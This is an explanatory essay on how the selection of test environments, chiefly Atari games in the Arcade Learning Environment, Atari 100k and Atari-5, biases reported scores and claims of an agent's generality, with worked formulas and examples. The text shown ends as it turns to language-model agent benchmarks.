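# How the choice of test environments shapes impressions of an agent's generality

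## What a claim of generality says, and what selection does to it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a score for the result. Researchers call an agent general when it does well at many different tasks without special preparation for each. The evidence comes from a limited set of games, simulators or other tasks that somebody chose. Even when every score is correct, an agent can look more capable than it is if the chosen tasks are easy, or less capable if they are hard.

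Much of the evidence on this comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home video game console. These games became a standard test for learning programs in the 2010s. The same problem occurs with simulated robots and agents built on language models.

### One game and its score

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick broken. The game can serve as an *environment*, which is a game, simulator or task in which a learning program, called an agent, acts and receives a score. The agent gets the picture on the screen, picks a joystick movement, and then gets a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. In Atari games the reward is usually the change in the score since the last frame. The agent starts with more or less random movements and gradually learns to prefer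 those that led to reward, which is called reinforcement learning. One complete training on an environment is a *run*, and two runs with identical settings can end at different scores through chance alone. The researcher chooses these settings, called *hyperparameters*, which include the learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the agent's behaviour).

A *benchmark suite* is a fixed collection of environments with rules for scoring agents on them. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned Atari games into one in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE), which they built on an existing emulator of the console. A program can play any supported game through the same interface, receiving a picture of 160 by 210 pixels and choosing one of 18 joystick actions. More than 500 games existed for the console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues argued that test environments should be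 varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party to keep out the experimenter's bias. Atari's programmers wrote for human players and had no learning algorithm to favour. The ALE is still in use. It supports more than 100 games according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment*, and Farama's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a new version from May 2026.

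Raw scores do not compare across games, since a decent human result is about 15 in Pong and over 13,000 in Q\*bert. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%:

human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

The best-known use of this scale is for the deep Q-network, or DQN, a Google DeepMind agent that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints its Breakout result of 401.2 points, compared with 31.8 for the human and 1.7 for random play. DQN's score on the scale is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. The reference values are not fully settled. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits the same DQN paper for its human scores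 but lists 30.5 for Breakout, which would raise DQN's score to 1,387% for the same play.

The 100% score comes from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes, with the sound off. It is a fair measure of competent play but a poor measure of the best human play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reported a median of about 4,400% for human world records on the same scale.

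### What the claim covers

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games with the same learning algorithm, network design and hyperparameters. DQN reached what they counted as human-level play, more than 75% of a human tester's score, on 29 of the games. They trained a separate network for each game, so the result concerns the generality of the learning method, not of any single trained network.

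Read narrowly, the 59% figure describes 49 games and requires no inference. But the paper's abstract refers to "a diverse array of challenging tasks", and Google Research's announcement, *From Pixels to Actions*, refers to "a wide variety of classic videogames". Both phrases extend the claim beyond those games. A claim of generality is about how one method in one configuration performs across a *target population*, which is all the environments the claim is meant to cover, tested or not. It can be stated as the agent's average score over that population or as the share of environments on which it passes. Unless the people making the claim name the population, nobody can work out what would count against it.

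*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes two different definitions of generality. Morris and colleagues grade generality by the minimum performance an agent reaches across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by the number and diversity of tasks the agent has mastered. The choice of test environments can distort the minimum more easily, because a single omitted environment can be the one where the agent fails.

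The broadest target population anyone has proposed comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. From the common features of ten earlier definitions of human intelligence they drew this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version takes in every environment that a computer could simulate, with a cap on the total reward each can pay out:

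Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Under this measure Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, ranks below a crude learner that picks up basic regularities everywhere.

No finite suite can determine an agent's score on this measure, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accepted both points and compared the situation to testing a sequence of digits for randomness. A sequence may pass every statistical test on a list and still follow a pattern, and someone who knows the list can construct one that does. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the definition still works for a restricted class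 of environments, such as games, but the problem remains if the suite omits even one environment in that class. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) gives a short proof. If two agents score equally on every tested environment and one does better on an untested environment, that agent is better over the population, but the test scores cannot show it.

The weights given to environments are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many different environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Most Atari averages weight every game equally, which is also a choice, though a less obvious one.

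### How selection shifts the average

A finite suite can still give a good estimate for a finite population, provided that the *selection rule*, the procedure that picks the test environments from the population, is unrelated to how well the agent performs. If the two are related, we can derive the size of the error with a few lines of algebra.

Give every environment in the target population two numbers. Let p be the agent's performance there and s the chance that the environment ends up in the report. Write E for the plain average over the whole population. The true average performance is then E[p]. In the report each environment counts in proportion to its chance of being there, so the average that readers see is, in expectation, about E[p·s] / E[s]. Subtract the truth:

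E[p·s] / E[s] − E[p] = (E[p·s] − E[p]·E[s]) / E[s] = Cov(p, s) / E[s]

The covariance, Cov(p, s), is positive when environments with high performance also tend to have a high chance of inclusion.

Suppose the agent scores 0.8 on half of the environments and 0.2 on the other half, so its true average is 0.50. Suppose also that each easy environment has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the report and each hard one has a 0.3 chance. Then E[s] is 0.6 and E[p·s] is (0.72 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.39, so the reported average is 0.39 / 0.6 = 0.65. The covariance is 0.39 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.09, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the same excess of 0.15 over the true average. The reported average is too high because the easy environments are three times as likely to appear, so they make up three quarters of the report instead of half. Cutting both chances to a third of their size would make the suite much smaller but leave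 the bias unchanged, because only the ratio between the chances matters.

Survey statisticians have long known this result, because people who answer questionnaires differ from people who do not. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the bias as the correlation between response and answer, times the spread of each, divided by the average chance of responding. It vanishes if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if the chance of responding is unrelated to the answer. His version is approximate, as is the one above, since both work with chances. An exact version exists for a sample already in hand. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces the chance s with a plain record of who got in (1) and who did not (0), and shows that

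sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between getting in and the quantity of interest, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. For a rough sense of scale, take 49 games from a population of 500. The middle factor is then about 3, so a correlation of only 0.1 between inclusion and performance moves the average by 0.3 standard deviations. A purely random draw of games would typically leave a correlation of about 0.045 by accident.

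A large sample does not correct for selection either. Meng estimated from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between being a Trump voter and answering the survey was about −0.005, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely to be in the data. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people would have been no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

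The formula does not depend on anyone's motives. A researcher with a small computing budget may prefer games with frequent rewards because agents learn them quickly, and agents also score well on those games, which is enough to make the covariance positive. *Selection on the outcome*, where someone keeps or drops an environment because of agents' scores on it, makes p depend directly on s. This can also be innocent, as when a researcher assumes a score of zero comes from a bug and drops the environment. The formula uses the recorded scores as given, so it does not account for the possibility that developers tuned the agent to the environments in the suite.

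The sign can also be negative. If the two chances in the example are swapped, so that the hard environments have the 0.9, the reported figure is 0.35 while the true figure is still 0.50. This happens whenever researchers retire environments that agents have already solved. They have good reason to do so, because a solved environment no longer separates a better method from a worse one. But an agent's average on the remaining environments will understate its average across the whole population.

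### Who does the selecting

An environment contributes to a published average only if the suite's designers included it, the researchers chose it for their paper, and it fit the research community's habits.

Designers decide what is available at all. The ALE's designers drew most of their original games at random, but from a list that they had first screened for things like a single-player mode. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gives an idea of how much designers' decisions can matter. It tested office-work agents in a full company setting, built before any tasks were written, and in small environments that two experts had each assembled around a given task. The experts' environments raised the pass rate by 9.1 and 8.2 percentage points overall, but three of them lowered it, one by 17.6 points. The experts were selecting material inside an environment rather than choosing between environments, and with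 eight tasks the individual figures are rough. Still, these differences arose even though both experts were presumably just trying to build a sensible test.

Researchers then choose among the environments that designers offer. According to Aitchison and colleagues, an early DQN paper used seven Atari games, a later paper on a method called A3C used five of those seven, and no standard subset emerged. They attribute this largely to cost, since few groups outside Google and DeepMind could afford the full set of 57 games. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that reinforcement learning gives researchers more freedom than fields such as computer vision to pick their own tasks and evaluation criteria, and so to fit the test to the method, perhaps without meaning to.

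Selection by community habit is harder to attribute to any one person. The DQN paper used the 49 games for which results existed from all the comparable earlier methods. That was a sensible rule for a comparison, but it meant that everyone who later compared their methods with DQN inherited earlier researchers' choices of games. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers' expectations and a few influential papers make some benchmarks the accepted ones, and researchers then develop their methods on those benchmarks. A method that happens to suit the accepted environments gets more attention and tuning, while one that would have done better elsewhere may not be developed beyond its first paper.

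In the formula, s is the chance of getting through all three stages, so modest preferences at each stage multiply. Suppose each stage favours the easier environments by a factor of 1.5 in the earlier population that is half 0.8 and half 0.2. One stage raises the reported average from 0.50 to 0.56, and three raise it to 0.66. An author who runs every environment in the suite removes one of the three stages, lowering the average to 0.62.

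## Choosing the environments: random draw, fixed suite or hand-picked set

Researchers can draw test environments at random from a list, use every environment in an established suite, or pick a few by hand. A random draw ensures that an environment's inclusion doesn't depend on how well the agent performs in it, so the result applies to the whole list, within sampling error. A fixed suite lets readers compare papers directly, and an author who runs all of it cannot leave out the games where the agent did badly. Picking by hand takes fewer resources and lets the researcher aim the test at one question. Atari research began with a random draw and gradually moved towards fixed suites and hand-picked sets.

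### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

Machine-learning researchers normally avoid testing a program on the data they built it with, because that inflates the score. Bellemare and colleagues applied the same rule to whole games when they introduced the ALE. They used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose hyperparameters and refine their methods, and kept 50 others for the final test. They wrote that a researcher would ideally run an agent on the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

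"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" drew its 50 test games at random from a filtered list. The list started with the 381 Atari 2600 games on Wikipedia in July 2012. Games stayed on it if they had their own Wikipedia page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes, which left 123. None of these conditions depends directly on how well an agent plays, though there could be an indirect link, since games with their own page are presumably better known. Strictly, the draw supports a claim about the 123 games, and extending it to the whole console requires an argument that the rest are similar.

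Chance still matters in a random draw. If n games come from a list of N, the sample average typically misses the list average by about

σ × √(1/n − 1/N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's scores across games. For 50 games out of 123 this is 0.11σ. For five games it would be 0.44σ, which is large enough to make a random draw of five a poor basis for any general claim.

The split between tuning and test games immediately revealed a weakness that results from the tuning games alone would have hidden. Bellemare and colleagues compared five ways of describing the state of the game to a simple learning algorithm. One of them, DISCO, tried to detect objects on the screen and track their position and speed. It did reasonably well on the tuning games, scoring 755 points in Asterix compared with 987 for the best of the five. It did much worse on unseen games, scoring 70 in Zaxxon, where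 the best method scored 3,365, and 2,720 in H.E.R.O., where the best scored 6,459.

### How the split disappeared

Later researchers kept the games but mostly dropped the split. DQN was tested on seven games in 2013 and on 49 in 2015. The 2016 paper on A3C first compared training speed on five games, then reported its main results on 57, which became the usual full set. Papers still differ on how many games the full set contains. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) uses 54 and leaves out Surround because a software library did not offer it, while other papers count 55 or 60. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) uses three sets: 20 games suggested in an earlier paper, 26 for agents with little training data, and 60 for some further experiments. The sets of 20 and 26 share only ten games.

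Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers were using the ALE after hundreds of papers. They found that the split between tuning and test games was applied inconsistently. Some researchers chose hyperparameters using scores on the entire suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. Both habits weaken a claim of generality. An agent tuned on all 60 games has no unseen games, so its score partly measures how well its designers fitted it to those 60. Tuning for each game also drops the requirement that a single configuration play every game. Machado and colleagues recommended returning to separate tuning and test games, but few researchers seem to have done so. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that this split has become less common and that papers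 now tend to present results on a single set of games.

Researchers had good reason to settle on fixed sets. If every group drew its own 50 games, a difference between two methods in different papers could come from the draw. Running both methods on the same games removes that source of noise. The ALE's designers had suggested drawing the games at random once and then keeping the set, to get the benefits of both a random draw and a fixed set. But a test set that everyone uses for years gradually turns into a tuning set, because researchers see the scores and adjust their next method to improve them.

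### Atari 100k keeps the games that somebody could learn

The clearest case of selection on the outcome in Atari research is a benchmark suite for sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, about 925 hours of play. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, limited the agent to 100,000 interactions, just under two hours of play.

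SimPLe gets around the shortage by learning to imitate the game. The agent first plays the real game, and a neural network learns from the recording to predict the next picture and the reward for any action. The agent then practises inside this predicted game, returns to the real one to collect more experience, and repeats the cycle 15 times. In total, it has about 100,000 real interactions and 15 million imagined ones.

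Kaiser and colleagues tested SimPLe on 26 games. They write in the main text that existing algorithms could solve these games, and specify in a footnote that they selected games with "non-random results using our method or the Rainbow algorithm" within 100,000 interactions. Rainbow, their main point of comparison, is a successor to DQN that combines six improvements. The rule therefore excluded any game on which both programs did no better than random play.

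This rule was reasonable for comparing SimPLe with Rainbow, because a game that neither method can begin to learn produces a tie and uses up computing time. The rule also didn't limit the set to SimPLe's best games. Bank Heist stayed in, presumably because Rainbow had learned something there, even though SimPLe did no better than random.

The rule distorts claims much more when they are about how well an agent plays Atari in general, because it removes the games where the agent would score close to zero. Across the 26 games, SimPLe's mean human-normalised score was 44.3% and its median 14.4%. If it had played at random level on the other 29 games in the 55-game version of the suite, its mean would have been about 21% and its median zero. This is only an illustration, but the rule implies random-level scores for any game that the group tried and dropped.

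The list of 26 games reflects what two programs could do at the time, so it also depended on how well the group had tuned Rainbow. Because earlier work had generally not tested agents on so little data, Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow for one million interactions, ten times the budget in the test. Other researchers later retuned it for the smaller budget. Kaiser and colleagues' updated count puts SimPLe ahead on 13 games and the retuned Rainbow ahead on 13, but Castro describes the retuned Rainbow as significantly stronger. They may disagree partly because one of the retuning papers compared its results with SimPLe's first preprint, whose scores Kaiser and colleagues later improved. A better-tuned Rainbow might have learned something on other games too, and these would then have qualified for the list.

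### How 26 games came to stand for Atari

Other groups adopted the 26 games, under the name Atari 100k, as the standard test of sample efficiency. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced EfficientZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead before each move. After two hours of play, it reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% of the human score. They described this as the first "super-human performance on Atari games with such little data". When describing the benchmark, they credit SimPLe and call the 26 games diverse, but don't mention the rule used to select them.

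EfficientZero's median score was sensitive to the choice of games. The agent beat the human reference on 14 of the 26 games. The two middle scores were Q\*bert at about 102% and Pong at 116%, and the next one down was Freeway at 74%. Adding two games with scores below Freeway's would have lowered the median to about 88%. Over the 55-game set, EfficientZero would have needed to reach human level on at least 14 of the 29 missing games to keep its median at or above 100%.

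*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then introduced BBF, an agent that reached human level on the same 26 games. BBF does not learn a model of the game. It uses a larger network than earlier agents of its type, learns from each piece of experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network so that it does not get stuck on early experience. Its interquartile mean score was above 1.0. This measure pools the runs from all games, discards the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest.

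Researchers still use the same 26 games. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* adopts them "to be consistent with the benchmark", *JEDI* (2026) follows what it calls the standard protocol, and *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five agents on the benchmark. Each paper reuses an earlier selection of games along with the published scores, as other groups did with DQN's 49 games.

The 26 games are not all easy, either. EfficientZero scored 97 points in Private Eye, against 69,571 for the human. Freeway was SimPLe's best case, where it learned more than ten times as efficiently as Rainbow, yet *NASDAQ* lists a score of zero on that game for DreamerV3, a much later agent. The bar for inclusion was low, since a game qualified if at least one of two programs did better than random play.

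### The games that Atari 100k left out

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on the 29 games outside the benchmark. They switched on sticky actions too, a setting in which the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. This makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

BBF scored lower on the full 55 games than on the 26 in Atari 100k, and Schwarzer and colleagues found the other 29 "significantly harder". The gap seems to come mostly from the games themselves rather than from fitting BBF to the 26 during development, because DQN also did worse on the 29, with an even larger drop. DQN's designers worked years before Atari 100k existed, so they could not have tuned it to that list. The 26 games were selected because two programs could learn them in two hours, and they were also easier for DQN, which had 500 times as much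 training.

On each of the two sets, BBF roughly matched DQN, which had trained for much longer. This is good evidence that BBF's efficiency is not confined to the games used to develop it. It is weaker evidence for the paper's closing claim of "super-human level performance on the ALE", because the human-level result is for the 26 selected games. On the whole set, BBF roughly matched DQN, which is a different standard from matching people.

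Schwarzer and colleagues also removed BBF's components one at a time and found that most of them helped more on the 29 unseen games than on the 26, possibly because the unseen games are harder. So although the selection makes the absolute level of play look too high, it may also hide part of the improvement from one method to the next.

### The case for a few games chosen on purpose

Testing on more games is not always the better use of a fixed compute budget, because it leaves fewer runs for each game. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers now commonly test agents on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience, and warn that this scale often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. A group with enough compute for 285 runs could do five on each of 57 games, or 57 on each of five games.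 The first plan covers more of the target population, but the second is much better for judging whether a difference between two methods on a given game is more than luck.

Which plan is better depends on the research question. Patterson and colleagues compare the agent to a laboratory rat in a maze, where the experimenter ultimately cares about how rats learn rather than how fast they finish. On this view, a researcher should choose an environment because it can reveal a particular property of an algorithm. They separate such studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible, and argue that confusing the two does harm. A demonstration on five favourable games is legitimate as long as nobody treats it as an estimate of performance on the other fifty.

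Small sets also need the most justification, because each game affects the result so much. A random draw of five games is too noisy, so researchers usually try to cover different kinds of game. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, for example, runs its main test on 54 games but, because of the cost, examines individual components on only the ALE's five original tuning games. By one classification, humans play two of the five optimally, an agent can exploit the scoring in another two, and rewards are rare in the fifth.

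A set of games described as balanced can still leave out hard ones, so the description is worth checking. *MHWA* (2026) trains on 14 games and tests its components on six of them, chosen for a "reasonably balanced mix" of difficulty and number of available actions. By the paper's labels, three are easy, three are medium and none is hard. That may be fine for comparing versions of one method, but it provides no evidence about which components matter in hard games.

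Researchers can also deliberately choose difficult games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports its main comparisons on ten games that it describes as challenging, with five runs per game for most methods. If these games are harder than the rest of the suite, an average over them will understate the agent's performance across the suite.

The choice of environments sometimes depends on what other people have released. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests AI models that take both images and text, uses 20 games chosen for the kind of motion they involve, how easily an observer can interpret a short stretch of play, and variety. It also compares the models with agents trained specifically for each game, but only on the 16 games for which such agents were publicly available. The trained agents ranked first on 14 of them. The researchers state that they did not select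 based on the trained agents' scores, but availability could still be related to performance if people are more likely to publish an agent that works.

*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) combines almost every selection method in its set of eight games. The researchers began with Atari-5, a five-game subset built to predict an agent's median score on the full Atari suite. They dropped one of the five, Double Dunk, because they had trouble training an expert that played substantially better than random. They then excluded Montezuma's Revenge, because its rewards are extremely rare, and drew four more games at random from the full suite.

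Dropping Double Dunk is selection on the outcome, but it is easy to defend here because the paper studies learning by imitation, which requires a competent expert. The exclusion narrows the target population to games for which the researchers could train one. Double Dunk was already awkward in the first ALE experiments, where the best of the simple strategies was in effect to refuse to play. The researchers disclose their exclusions, so readers can judge them. They "strongly suspect" that their results hold for most Atari games, but explicitly do not claim this for Montezuma's Revenge.

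Patterson and colleagues urge caution about the related habit of removing outlying runs. Animal researchers often exclude animals that perform very badly, and can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge. The same problem seems to apply to excluding whole games, because when an agent fails to learn a game, researchers usually cannot tell whether the failure is an irrelevant oddity or a real limit of the method.

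### Suites built by the people who use them

Both hand-picked games and entire suites may also be biased by who designed them. Castro, a co-author of BBF, argues that environments should come from people with no stake in reinforcement learning, as the Atari games did. Researchers built many recent suites specifically for reinforcement learning, which Castro calls a form of experimenter bias. Someone who designs both the environment and the agent may unintentionally reward the behaviour that the agent is good at producing.

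Independently designed games such as Pong weren't made to isolate a particular skill, so a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can remember something for exactly 100 steps will probably have to build the test. Castro prefers to solve this by extending existing suites. Researchers have already made versions of the ALE that hide part of the screen, accept continuous joystick movements or add more players. Extending a suite keeps the original designers' games, although the researcher still decides what to change.

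These two positions can be reconciled. A purpose-built environment is well suited to finding out why a method works or fails, but it is poor evidence of generality because its builder chose it with the method in mind. For assessing generality, Castro recommends that researchers state which games they used for tuning and which for testing, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the test games. This is close to the ALE's original design.

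### Twelve games and a reason for each

*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi, Du et al., 2026) gives an example of a small, carefully justified set of environments. Agents such as DQN store their last million or so experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Panahi and colleagues wanted to shrink this memory by a factor of 10 to 50 without losing performance.

They first used Pinball, a small simulated environment in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. Pinball needs so little computation that they could run each method 100 times. They could also compare the agent's predictions with the rewards that followed, which helped them find what was wrong with simpler ways of compressing the memory. They then moved to 12 Atari games, with ten runs each. To save computation, they used 50 million frames instead of the usual 200 million.

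Five of the 12 are the Atari-5 games, taken as a group. The paper gives a separate reason for each of the other seven:

| Game | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Pong | Rare, delayed rewards |
| Breakout | A baseline with smooth changes in score |
| Seaquest | Complex, cyclic dynamics |
| Centipede | Constantly changing input |
| Ms. Pac-Man | High variance from unpredictable ghosts |
| Beam Rider | Abrupt changes between sectors |
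| Space Invaders | Irreversible changes and large, rare rewards |

With a memory one tenth the size, the new method beat the large memory on six games, tied on one and did slightly worse on five. With one fiftieth, it did at least as well on five of the 12 games but somewhat worse overall. The summary's claim that the method matches the large memory across this whole range is slightly overstated, but the results for each game show where it falls short.

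All seven reasons describe the games and none refers to how an agent scored, so as stated they do not select on the outcome. They are still a weaker safeguard than a random draw. A researcher could write an equally sensible reason for almost any game in the ALE, before or after seeing the results, and the list does not explain why Pong, for example, represents delayed rewards better than Montezuma's Revenge would. That choice matters especially for this method, because Panahi and colleagues mention that one benefit of a large memory is that it retains old experience needed in games where rewards are hard to find.

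## Measuring how much the choice of subset changes the result

Readers cannot tell from the reasons Panahi and colleagues give for their 12 games whether another 12 would have led to the same conclusion. If scores for several agents are published for every environment in a suite, anyone can check this by calculation, without training any agents. The check uses only published scores, so it cannot detect unreported experiments.

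### Recomputing the ranking for every subset

The measurement uses a table with one row per agent and one column per environment. Averaging each row gives a ranking of the agents. Averaging over only some of the columns gives another ranking, and this is repeated for every subset of a chosen size. The result is how often the top agent in a subset differs from the top agent in the full table.

Here is an invented example with three agents and four games, using human-normalised scores in per cent:

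| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

On all four games, B comes first and C last. There are six ways to choose two of the games:

| Games | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 80 | 60 | 35 | A |
| 1 and 3 | 55 | 60 | 55 | B |
| 1 and 4 | 65 | 60 | 30 | A |
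| 2 and 3 | 45 | 60 | 70 | C |
| 2 and 4 | 55 | 60 | 45 | B |
| 3 and 4 | 30 | 60 | 65 | C |

Each agent wins on two of the six pairs of games. Someone who wanted to promote C, the weakest agent overall, could report only games 2 and 3, where it leads by ten points, without misstating any scores.

Counting winners ignores the rest of the ranking, so researchers also use Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of agents at a time:

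τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Games 1 and 4 give the order A, B, C, while the full set gives B, A, C. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so τ is 1/3. If there are no ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree.

### Six winners from the same eight tasks

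Dehghani and colleagues measured how the choice of tasks changes model rankings on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, using scores from 55 models. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. They also produced almost 60 different rankings of the top three or top five models.

The count does not show how narrowly each winner won. Many of the 55 models were variations on the same basic design, so their scores were probably close, and small differences could change the winner. The result is therefore more relevant to claims that a new method beats its close competitors than to claims about large differences in ability.

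Dehghani and colleagues also examined offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of play and never acts during training. They chose it because its results vary less from run to run, so less of the disagreement between rankings is due to chance. They ranked seven methods on each of 46 Atari games and compared each ranking with the ranking by median human-normalised score over all 46. The average τ was about 0.49. It was 0.54 in a separate comparison between the rankings on nine simulated control tasks and the ranking by mean score over those tasks.

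A τ of 0.49 means that about three quarters of the pairs of methods are in the same order on a typical game as in the overall ranking. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so about five are reversed. Larger subsets would normally match the overall ranking better, but a reader who sees only one game from a new paper learns fairly little about how the method would rank over the suite.

### Choosing five games to stand for 57

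Aitchison and colleagues wanted a small set of games that would give nearly the same result as the full suite. They estimated that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games would take 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and cost between about $10,700 and $35,800 to rent. They searched for the games whose scores best predicted the 57-game median, rather than trying to cover different kinds of game.

They collected published results for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had scores on at least 40 games. They then put each human-normalised score x, in per cent, on a logarithmic scale:

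φ(x) = log₁₀(1 + max(0, x))

A score of 10% becomes about 1, 100% becomes about 2 and 1,000% becomes about 3. Without this conversion, the few games where agents score thousands of per cent would dominate the calculation. Scores below random play count as zero.

For any five games, they fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the median:

φ(median) ≈ c₁φ(x₁) + c₂φ(x₂) + c₃φ(x₃) + c₄φ(x₄) + c₅φ(x₅)

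The model has no constant term, so an agent that plays at random gets a predicted score of zero. To test a set of games, they used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the algorithms into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, measured the error on the tenth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. They dropped one game, Surround, because too few algorithms had scores for it. They then tested every possible set of five from the remaining games, about 3.8 million sets, and kept the one with the lowest error. The search took about an hour on a 12-core computer.

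The best set, which they named Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. They compared it with other sets, including the seven games from the 2013 DQN paper:

| Set | Number of games | R² | Approximate error in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-10 | 10 | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Atari-5 | 5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Name This Game alone | 1 | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| DQN's seven games | 7 | 0.756 | 38.9% |

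R² is the share of the variation between algorithms, here on the logarithmic scale, that the regression accounts for. Even one well-chosen game predicted the median better than the seven games used for DQN. Pong, one of those seven, barely separates algorithms because most of them reach its low maximum score.

Scores on five Atari games can predict scores on the full set of 57 well because many of the games test similar things. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with nearly the same rules, had the most similar scores. Regressions on scores from the five games in the Atari-5 subset explained 71.5% of the variation in log scores across all 57 games.

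The error of about 10% is probably somewhat optimistic for new work. It is an average, and the published abstract describes the estimates as "generally" within 10%. The search also picked the best of 3.8 million sets using results from only 62 algorithms, so some of the winning set's advantage may be luck, even with cross-validation.

Aitchison and colleagues tested Atari-5 on a paper that was not in their data. It underestimated the median scores of the paper's four algorithms by an average of 18.9%, which they suspect was due to different game settings. It ranked the algorithms correctly except for C51 and IQN, which received almost equal scores of 96 and 95. IQN's true median was 18% higher than C51's, at 129 versus 109. The paper's main conclusion, that its new method beat both C51 and IQN but lost to Rainbow, would have been the same.

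### Improvements that five games cannot register

The proof by Aitchison and colleagues applies to any subset, however carefully chosen. If an agent improves only on the omitted games, its subset score cannot reflect the improvement, even with extra runs or different weights.

Suppose one agent scores at least as high as another on every game and higher on at least one. A subset score can guarantee at most that it won't rank the first agent below the second. A weighted sum guarantees this as long as none of the weights is negative, because each of the first agent's terms is at least as large as the second's. A more flexible formula, such as a neural network, might predict the median more accurately but could reverse the order of the two agents.

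How much a particular subset misses in practice depends on how well the chosen games predict the omitted ones, which the proof does not establish. Atari-5 predicts scores poorly on *hard-exploration games*, where rewards are so rare that random trial and error seldom finds them. Many of the algorithms in the data did no better than random play on these games, so nearly all their scores were close to zero. Because regression relies on variation, a game on which almost every algorithm scores zero cannot help predict the median, and the search does not select it. The other games also cannot predict which rare agent will succeed on it.

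Using the median as the target makes this worse. The median of 57 scores is the 29th highest. If an agent improved from zero to just below its median on seven hard games, its median would not change, so even a perfect prediction of the median would not reflect the improvement. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing hard-exploration games individually when they matter for an algorithm.

Skiing is hard to predict for a different reason. The game gives the whole score only at the end, and agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties. Algorithms that did better on typical Atari games such as Alien or Frostbite tended to do worse on Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5.

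### When the agents change

Atari-5's weights were fitted to results from past algorithms, so its predictions are reliable only if new algorithms behave similarly. Researchers have recently tested this assumption on language-model agents, whose high evaluation costs are a strong incentive to use fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for a single evaluation on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

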